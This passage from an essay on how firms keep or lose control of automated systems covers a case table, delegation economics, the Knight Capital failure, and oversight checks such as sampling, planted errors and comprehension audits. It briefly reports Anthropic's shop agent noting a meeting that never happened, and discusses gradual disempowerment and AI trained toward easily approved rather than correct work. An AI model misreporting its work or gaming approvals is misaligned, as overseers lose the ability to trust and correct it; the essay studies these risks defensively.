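| The Finnish accounting firm | Yes, but staff rarely looked | No, staff no longer knew the work well enough | Yes, managers dropped the software | No, recovery took about two years |
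| Anthropic in Project Vend | Mostly, though the agent noted a meeting that never happened | Yes, from the shop's balance | Yes, people took back control | Yes, people could run a snack shop |

A system's performance is a poor guide to whether a firm controls it. Project Vend had some of the worst results, yet the least loss of control. The agent sold goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, but Anthropic could see that the shop was losing money and could step in. The accounting firm lost more control, even though its software hardly ever made a mistake.

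Zillow could have lowered its offers on any day of 2021, but that ability was useless because the company learned what its homes would sell for only after it had bought them.

The insurers kept most of their control, and the harm fell on patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war. The weapon is under his control, and he is to blame for what it does. If the lawsuits against the insurers are right, the insurers are more like that commander than like owners who have lost control of a machine. If they sincerely wanted accurate decisions, as they say, they failed to judge how accurate the decisions were, since they couldn't learn from successful appeals how many of the other denials were wrong.

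Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because losing any one ability counts as losing control. A bakery can't manage without electricity, but we wouldn't say it had lost control of its ovens. The supply is the same every day, and the baker would notice at once if it failed. Dependence becomes a loss of control when the system or the firm's needs can change and the firm can't detect the change or can't respond to it. The accounting firm meets this stricter test, because its staff couldn't specify what a replacement system had to do.

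### Many small delegations

Each case in the table concerns one system, but a firm may hand over a process in small steps, each of them sensible. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the accumulated risk "automation debt" and measure it by the share of working time that a firm has automated:

ρ = minutes of work automated / total minutes of work in the process

They recommend a warning when ρ reaches 0.80, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in the process. Suppose the garden shop's advertising would take six hours a week by hand. Choosing audiences, writing ads, setting bids and dividing the budget would take 330 minutes, choosing a goal would take 10, and comparing the results with the shop's own profits would take 20. Automating the first group of tasks gives a ρ of 0.92, so the warning appears. If the shop then stops making the comparison and relies on the platform's count, it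 loses its means of judging the system. Yet ρ rises only to 0.97, because it weights tasks by time, which is a poor measure of how much they contribute to control.

The exception for regulation is even weaker. It would exempt a claims process from the warning if the law requires a doctor to decide, even if the doctor spent a second on each claim.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about whole societies, which they call "gradual disempowerment". In their scenario, AI replaces human work and thinking bit by bit in the economy, culture and government, and no AI system needs to seize power suddenly. Institutions now serve people partly because they need workers, customers and citizens. As that need fades, people lose influence over the institutions, possibly permanently.

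Competition could drive this loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values. A firm that checked its AI's work more carefully would lose business to firms that didn't.

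None of the five cases comes close to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term for situations where people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic way of restoring it. Dependence or a temporary handover doesn't qualify. Zillow closed its home-buying business, and the accountants relearned their work. The paper adds that formal authority can outlast influence, which also applies to firms. A manager who signs everything a system proposes still has formal authority but may have little influence over the decisions.

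Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who resist, organise or change their minds. Some businesses' responses partly support this objection. Klarna brought people back, and the accounting firm made training compulsory. But both acted after the damage was done, and Meta hasn't restored the placement controls it removed, despite advertisers' complaints.

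The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that some people would still own companies and other capital even if people no longer earned wages. It holds that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either leave power with a small group of people or depend on AI systems that don't pursue what their owners want. The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, which may be true of a society with many people watching for trouble. But the accounting firm used its software for years without noticing what its staff had forgotten.

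Another argument in the post challenges the working definition more directly. Handing decisions to an AI system that shares our aims and is more competent than we are could increase our effective control, because we would get more of what we want. The garden shop's owner might well get better results from Meta's choices than from guessing at audiences. But if the owner can't measure those results independently, they can't tell whether the shop has gained control or merely been lucky.

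### Agencies, brokers and managers

Firms have long delegated to people they couldn't watch. A shop that hires an advertising agency doesn't see every choice the agency makes, relies on its reports and may know little about buying ads. If the shop is still in control, it seems odd to say it loses control by using Advantage+ instead.

Economists analyse delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarises the main results on delegation, which are that it saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the two have different aims and the agent's work is hard to check. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which passes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. So a manager who approves whatever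 the agent proposes has only formal authority.

The objection is right that hidden information and conflicting interests are not new. For example, an agency that charges 10% of its client's spending earns $5 more when the client wastes another $50.

It can also make sense to use a delegate with somewhat different aims. Suppose the shop's owner chooses the better of two options 60% of the time. The platform picks the better option for its own aims 80% of the time, and the two parties' aims agree in a proportion *q* of decisions. When they disagree, the platform serves the owner only by mistake, so its choice is right for the owner with probability:

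0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

The owner does better to delegate if *q* is above two-thirds. For choosing a photograph, *q* might be 0.95, so the platform would be right 77% of the time. For deciding how much to spend, *q* might be 0.5, and the platform would be right only half the time. The owner should therefore delegate the choice of photograph but not the budget. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws a similar contrast between being willing to delegate any decision at all to a system with different values, which requires near-perfect alignment, and delegating a particular kind of decision, which has a much less strict condition.

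With a human agency, the shop also has remedies. It can pay the agency a share of profits instead of a share of spending, ask to see the invoices, or hire someone else to check the agency's work, but it can't offer Meta a different contract. Park describes a version of this problem, "stacked delegation", in firms that use AI models to advise on decisions. The firm delegates judgement to a model, but the vendor has already limited what the model will recommend. The firm can reword its questions or redesign its procedures, but only within those limits.

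Park expresses the limit mathematically. Suppose a model recommends one of two options in a proportion *p* of runs when the question is neutral, with *p* at least one half. Let κ be how far the vendor's training allows the model's behaviour to move, measured as a distance between probability distributions. A firm with good reasons to prefer the other option can reverse the recommendation only if:

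κ ≥ ½ ln(0.5 / *p*) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.90, the model needs a κ of at least 0.51. If *p* is 0.99, it needs at least 1.61, about three times as much. A firm can't look up κ, but it can test whether a recommendation changes when the circumstances do. In Park's experiments, a model was much less able to change its recommendation after the vendor's alignment training. Some of this rigidity is useful, since few firms would want an adviser that recommends hiding a safety fault after a bad quarter, but the vendor decides how rigid the model is.

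Automation can also increase the combined size of mistakes. Suppose 100 human buyers each price one home, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of $20,000. The average error then has a standard deviation of only $2,000, because high and low errors mostly cancel out. If one model prices all the homes and its errors come entirely from a shared forecast, the standard deviation of the average stays at $20,000. Real buyers read the same news and share some errors, so the actual difference is smaller.

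Leaving is often harder too. If the shop dismisses its agency, another one can take over the same advertising accounts. If it leaves Meta, it keeps its photographs and sales records but loses access to Meta's audience and predictions about who will buy.

These differences don't apply to every automated system, and they can also apply where nothing is automated. The accounting software had no obvious conflict of interest, and a small firm may have little power over its only bank. Meta's position is unusual because it sells the space, chooses what the advertiser buys and counts the results, all on terms the advertiser can't renegotiate. Firms normally avoid letting one employee both pay the bills and keep the only record of the payments, however honest that employee is.

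### Whether an advertiser who can leave is in control

The garden shop can switch off its campaign in under a minute. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Leaving Meta is clearly a real option. The owner weighs the sales the shop would lose by leaving against the controls it loses by staying, and decides to stay, much as a shopkeeper might accept a high rent for a good location. On this view, the shop has made a hard bargain but hasn't lost control.

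The counterargument is that stopping a system is different from directing it. An owner who can only accept everything or leave has no say over where the ads run or who sees them. The threat to leave also has little effect if Meta knows the shop can't afford to.

The cost of leaving Meta determines how much Meta can worsen its terms before the shop leaves. Suppose the shop spends $6,000 a month on ads, Meta credits them with 300 sales, and each sale is worth $40 before advertising costs. By that count, the ads earn a profit of $6,000 a month. The owner thinks it would take six months without that profit to build up other channels that do equally well, so leaving would cost $36,000. Spread over two years, that is $1,500 a month, so the owner would accept changes that cost the shop up to that amount.

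Meta makes the decisions within that range, and the shop makes them only beyond it. It seems fair to say that the shop is partly in control, since it can choose whether to advertise on Meta but has little control over how. A company that gets a tenth of its sales from Meta has a much narrower range to worry about, even if it uses the same settings.

The calculation also depends on Meta's count of sales. If only 60% of the sales credited to the ads would not have happened without them, the ads bring in 180 extra sales and a profit of $1,200 a month. Leaving would then cost $7,200, and the owner should tolerate changes that cost no more than $300 a month. An owner who can't judge the system independently may therefore feel five times as dependent on it as the shop is. Stopping the ads in half the shop's territory for six weeks would give a rough idea of which figure is closer.

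## Checks that keep human oversight effective

A regional test would show the garden shop's owner how much the shop depends on Meta, and it is one of several checks a firm can build around an automated system. It makes sense to start with checks that work without anyone's attention, such as spending caps, and then add those that take a reviewer's time. Few of these checks have had a proper trial in a working business, so the evidence for most of them comes from laboratory experiments, one very expensive accident and simple calculations.

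### Sorting decisions by what they could cost

A firm can't review everything carefully, so it has to decide where to spend its reviewers' attention. The size of a single decision is a poor guide. A better one is how much the firm could lose before somebody stops a fault:

possible loss = loss per bad decision × bad decisions per hour × hours until someone stops the system

Suppose an online furniture wholesaler has automated three jobs. One system places a $20,000 factory order each week. The factory accepts cancellations for two days, so a manager who checks each order within a day can cancel a bad one at almost no cost. A second system pays about 40 refunds an hour, averaging $30. If it pays every claim during an eight-hour day, the wholesaler loses at most $9,600. A third changes prices overnight, when nobody is at work. If it lists a $400 chair at $4, and 60 an hour sell for ten hours,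 the wholesaler loses $237,600.

Most managers would want to approve the factory order in advance because it is the largest single decision. That is reasonable, since such orders are rare and can wait. The refunds need a daily cap and occasional checks of a sample. The prices need a limit that works overnight without staff, such as a rule that blocks any cut of more than 30%.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that AI agents ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement and that software check the rest. They also recommend showing reviewers related actions in one batch, because a finished piece of work is easier to judge than a long series of small steps.

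A setting that affects every decision needs more checking than any single decision. Zillow's automatic additions, for example, came to affect most of its offers.

The speed of a failure matters as much as money. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between the first warning sign and the failure limits what a person can do about it. A supervisor can't protect the firm from a fault that can ruin it before staff can work out what is happening.

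### Hard limits and the Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its automated systems built up billions of dollars in unwanted positions in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

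Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On the eighth server, the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

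The faulty code processed 212 customer orders on August 1. For each one, it kept sending new orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded, which produced 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- No second technician checked the installation. The SEC thought that a simple double-check could have found the missed server.
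- From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them.
- When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but their screen didn't display limits, and nothing blocked further orders once the account had passed it.
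- Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This started the old function on those servers too.

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second if it had blocked new orders. A $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

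A hard limit also costs money, because it will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Suppose a broker's limit does this four times a year and each stop loses $50,000 of business. The limit then costs $200,000 a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents a $460 million loss at least once every 2,300 years. A firm whose largest possible loss is small benefits much less from a strict limit and can set its limits more loosely.

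Someone also needs the authority to disconnect the system and a rule about when to do so. Knight had no such procedure, so its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. The company had already had a smaller failure the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

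### Measuring results from outside the system

A system can stay within hard limits on how much it does and still do its job badly. For example, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop sold metal cubes below cost without breaking its rule against a negative balance. A firm therefore needs to measure the results independently of the system and its vendor.

An effective check can be very simple. Knight had no check that compared the orders entering its router with the orders leaving it. The difference between 212 orders going in and millions coming out would have been hard to miss. An insurer could ask doctors who have no denial targets to reread some denied claims, and an advertiser can run a holdout test.

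Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging people's reliance on AI by whether they achieved their goal, and waiting long enough to find out. This may be clear at once for a factual question but take days or weeks for advice or a plan. Resale prices were a good measure for Zillow, but it bought thousands more homes before it knew them. When results take this long, the firm should limit how much the system can do in the meantime.

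Outside measurement also costs money, though often less than it seems. Suppose the garden shop stops its ads in half its territory for six weeks. If the ads earn $6,000 a month, as Meta's count of sales implies, the test costs about $4,200 in lost profit. If they earn $1,200 a month, it costs about $840. The shop loses the larger amount only if the ads are as profitable as Meta's count implies, and in that case it can afford the loss.

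The person who measures a result should not benefit if it is good. For example, an agency that earns a percentage of its client's ad spending is a poor choice to judge whether the spending was worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues apply this principle to reviewers, who shouldn't benefit from approving the AI's work.

### Reading fewer decisions properly

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, and the firm has one reviewer who works 480 minutes a day. If she reads everything, she has about 29 seconds for each decision and might catch 30% of the errors. She could instead spend three minutes on each of 160 decisions and catch 80% of the errors among them. She would review the 60 that look riskiest, which contain 10 of the errors, and another 100 picked at random from the rest.

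| | Read all 1,000 | Read the 60 riskiest and 100 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 29 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Errors among the decisions read | 20 | about 11 |
| Share of those errors caught | 30% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 6 | about 9 |
| Errors that get through | 14 | about 11 |

The reviewer catches 50% more errors in the same working day by closely checking the 60 riskiest decisions instead of skimming them all. The advantage depends on how well the firm can identify risky decisions, for example by looking for large sums, unusual customers or new products. If those 60 decisions contained only six errors, the two methods would do equally well. If the firm's selection were no better than chance, she would catch fewer than three errors and would do better skimming everything.

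She needs the 100 random decisions each day to estimate the error rate in the 840 decisions that nobody reads, even though she would probably find more errors by reading the next 100 on the risk list. After 20 working days she has read 2,000 random decisions and found about 17 errors. If she catches 80% of errors, the true number was about 21, or roughly 1.1%, which means about nine of the unread decisions are wrong each day. Chance alone could move the monthly estimate to anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.6%. A single day's sample is therefore nearly useless, but a rise to 3% over a month would be a clear warning.

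Data protection law may rule this method out for some decisions. If the system refuses loans, the 840 unread refusals would count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR, even if the reviewer read the others carefully. The firm would then need either more reviewers or one of the legal exceptions.

### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

People who see a recommendation first are more likely to agree with it. A firm can avoid this by having reviewers record their own view before the system's answer appears. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think.

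*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or first give their own answer, which they could then change. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

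| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The steps made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, participants with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its advice immediately. A forcing step is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

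The three steps also did about equally well. The experiment supports making people pause, but it doesn't show that recording a view works better than a 30-second wait. The better reason to record a view is that the firm can later compare the reviewer's answer with the system's.

Later studies are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI had produced a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. Before judging the draft, participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that answered no questions. In a second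 analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group judged the drafts less accurately than the group with no questions. The researchers recommend asking about assumptions, but their results give firms little reason to expect much benefit from it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing steps may worsen automation bias in some settings. Medicine used these methods before AI, with mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in one study, but training in forcing strategies made no difference in another.

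A system's explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A firm could therefore make answers easier to check. For example, a claims reviewer can check a proposed denial in a minute if the doctor's letter appears beside it, whereas a paragraph explaining the system's recommendation mostly adds to her reading.

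Recording a view roughly doubles the work of reaching a decision, and the evidence for it is mixed, so it makes more sense for the 60 riskiest decisions than for all 160.

### Planting known errors

The review example assumed that the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she reads. A real firm wouldn't know this figure, but it could estimate it by adding known errors to the work she reviews and counting how many she catches. It couldn't calculate the figure from the errors she normally reports, because nobody counts the ones she misses.

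Suppose a firm plants 50 wrong decisions among those a reviewer checks over a month, and she catches 40. Her detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If she also finds 17 errors in a random sample of real decisions, the sample probably contains about 21. If she had caught only 20 of the planted errors, her detection rate would be about 40%, and the sample would probably contain about 42 errors. That is twice as many, although she would still have reported 17.

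Planted errors also help explain a fall in the number of reported errors. If the reviewer found nine errors a day in January and finds five in June, the system may have improved or she may have stopped looking closely. If she still catches 80% of the planted errors, the system has probably improved. If she now catches about 45%, her reduced attention explains the whole drop.

Airport security uses the same method. Software adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, planted commands likewise made it possible to measure how many the testers would approve.

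Planted errors might keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance, since people supervising the coding agent were much better at catching a hidden defect when they had just seen a failure. A reviewer whose system fails once in 1,000 decisions may see no error for days. Two or three planted errors a day would give her some to find and take less than ten minutes of her time. The coding result came from very few people, though, so the effect on alertness is less certain than the value of planted errors as a measurement.

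Planting errors to test reviewers has practical risks. A planted denial must never reach a patient, so the software has to withdraw it whatever the reviewer decides. The errors must also resemble real ones. If the firm plants a $9,000 charge for a vitamin test, everyone will catch it, and the firm will overestimate how well its reviewers catch subtle mistakes. The firm's own past errors, with the names and dates changed, are a good source.

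Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a change of task or more training. This seems wiser than punishment, because reviewers who lose pay for missing planted errors have a reason to warn each other about them, which makes the measurement worthless.

### Tracking overrides

Most firms could easily record overrides, which are human decisions that replace the system's, but the number of overrides is hard to interpret. A reviewer who never overrides the system may not be paying attention, or the system may be excellent. Frequent overrides may mean that the reviewer is catching errors or, like the recruiters in the hiring experiment, replacing good advice with worse judgement.

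A firm can learn whether overrides correct mistakes or introduce them by having someone check a sample later. Suppose a reviewer overrides 50 decisions in a month, and the check finds that 30 corrected a mistake and 20 introduced one. If each mistake costs $100, she saved the firm a net $1,000, which it can compare with the cost of her time. The firm should also check some of the decisions she accepted, or it will miss the errors she let through.

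If reviewers record their view first, the firm can also measure how far the system moves them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure for this called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (system's answer − first answer)

Suppose an analyst values a house at $400,000, sees that the system values it at $430,000 and settles on $424,000. She moved $24,000 of the $30,000 difference, so the weight she gave the system's value is 0.8. A high weight is fine if the system is usually closer to the eventual sale price, but it is a warning sign if it stays at 0.8 for types of house that the system gets wrong. The share of recommendations a reviewer accepts doesn't show whether she relied on the system, because she may have reached the same answer by herself.

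Mitchell and colleagues would also track how long reviews take and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. A reviewer who spends less time on each decision but approves the same share may have stopped paying attention or may have become faster. Planted errors could show which. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work to improve it. For example, if a manager required reviewers to override 5% of decisions, they would do so even if fewer were wrong.

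Productivity targets can undo these checks. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets often reward staff for accepting the AI's output quickly. A monthly scorecard of cases cleared, like the one Cigna sent its doctors, rewards the behaviour that planted errors are meant to detect.

### Rotation and practice without the system

Tiredness and loss of skill need different remedies. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Shorter sessions and regular breaks might prevent some of that decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with dividing long tasks among several people.

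Another suggestion is to rotate reviewers between tasks, which may relieve boredom but can put someone in charge of work they don't understand. Advanced programmers fixed far more of the coding agent's hidden defects than beginners did, so a rotation that replaced experts with newcomers would probably do more harm than tiredness. Having people alternate between reviewing one kind of work and doing it themselves avoids this problem and keeps their skills in use.

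Suppose a claims assessor reviews 160 claims a day with the system's help but only 48 without it, at ten minutes each. An assessor who worked unaided one day a week would review 112 fewer claims that week, and doing so one day a month would reduce the loss to about a quarter as much over time. But several people could then take over if the system failed. The firm would also learn how accurate its staff are without the system, which it needs to know before it trusts their overrides.

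One way to check human oversight is to ask people to explain the work they are responsible for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for laboratories where AI writes most of the code. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, and the people responsible explain it without AI, much as a student defends a thesis. No one person has to know everything, but someone must understand each important part. If they can't explain it well enough, development of that work stops until they can.

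Nobody seems to have tested such audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they may have to explain themselves, and they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did. An ordinary firm could use a milder version of these audits. If the Finnish accountants had worked through one depreciation schedule by hand each year, their managers would have learned, before giving up the software, what the staff no longer knew.

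### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues think these remedies are urgent because supervising AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. They put it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is a position paper, which argues from other people's research, and the argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them. The same user wants the task finished and also has to decide whether each step is safe.
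2. Under this load, users fall back on shortcuts. They approve a plan because it is fluent, or assume that code is correct because it passes the automatic tests.
3. Since the agent does the work, users get less practice and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. Later versions would then produce work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is right.

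The second step has good support, including Anthropic's experiment. The third fits what happened to the Finnish accountants, but there is still little evidence from AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from programmers and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither measures how well people supervise agents. They present the fourth step only as a potential feedback loop. The slogan also combines tiredness, which a break can relieve, with a loss of skill that took the accounting firm about two years to repair.

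Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These differences may make adapting harder, but they do not prove that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users supervise differently from beginners, though it is unclear whether they supervise better.

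Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree with the view that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs of what the agent did, will solve the problem. Several of their own remedies are tools, but they argue that explanations can be wrong or can anchor a reader's judgement, and that no screen design will help someone who has been approving requests all day. This is their most convincing answer to other views, because the information was available at Zillow and Cigna, but company rules and workloads kept people from using it.

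The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current methods rely partly on users' ratings. Users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, so a system trained on those ratings could become harder to supervise. They also argue that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

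A harder objection is that if software is much better at a check, the firm should let the software do it and stop worrying about the reviewer's attention. In experiments, Anthropic's automatic check blocked most of the dangerous commands that its human testers approved. Mitchell and colleagues would accept leaving checks that need no judgement to software, so the disagreement is about how many checks do need it. Deciding whether a patient can go home probably needs more judgement than blocking a command that deletes files.

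### The checks in one advertising account

Suppose the garden shop's owner keeps the $200-a-day Advantage+ campaign and wants to stay in charge of it. She can't review 20,000 views a day, so she mostly checks the settings, the finished ads and the shop's own accounts.

| Check | What the owner does | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Each month, confirms the daily budget, the bid cap, the blocked placements and the AI features she has switched off | 4 |
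| Outside measure | Each month, compares the shop's profit with the sales Meta credits to the ads | 12 |
| Regional test | Once a year, stops the ads in half the territory for six weeks | 4 |
| Sample | Each week, looks at ads as customers see them | 13 |
| Own view first | Each week, guesses the result before opening Ads Manager | 4 |
| Planted errors | Each month, has an employee put a mistake in a draft ad | 3 |
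| Overrides | Each week, notes which of Meta's suggestions she refused and why | 4 |
| Practice | Each quarter, runs a small campaign by hand somewhere else | 12 |

She should decide the campaign goal, the budget, the prices and any new ad herself, because these decisions are rare and affect everything else. She should also switch off the features that let Meta's AI change her ads, since customers may see the changes before she does, and confirm each month that those features are still off. The weekly check of live ads is meant to catch any changes that still get through, such as a stretched photograph of a patio.

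The owner also needs a rule for when to pause the campaign, written down before anything goes wrong. Suppose the shop normally sells 70 items a week while the ads run. Chance alone would typically move that by about eight in either direction, so a week below 45 almost certainly has some other cause. She could pause the campaign at that point and look for it, unless the season explains the drop, as it might in January for a shop that sells garden furniture.

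Some of these checks work poorly in a business this small. Her record of refused suggestions will rarely show whether she was right to refuse them, because the shop makes too few sales to measure the effect of one setting. A planted mistake tests only whether she reads her drafts, and an owner who works alone can't plant one for herself. An agency with 30 clients would get much more from both checks, since it could compare results across accounts and see which of its managers had stopped checking.

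Together, the checks take about 56 hours a year. At $40 an hour that is $2,240, or 3% of the $73,000 the shop spends on ads. The shop may also lose some profit during the regional test. A shop that spent $5 a day on ads would pay more for the checks than for the ads, so it would do better to set the budget cap, switch off the AI edits and look at its own accounts once a month.
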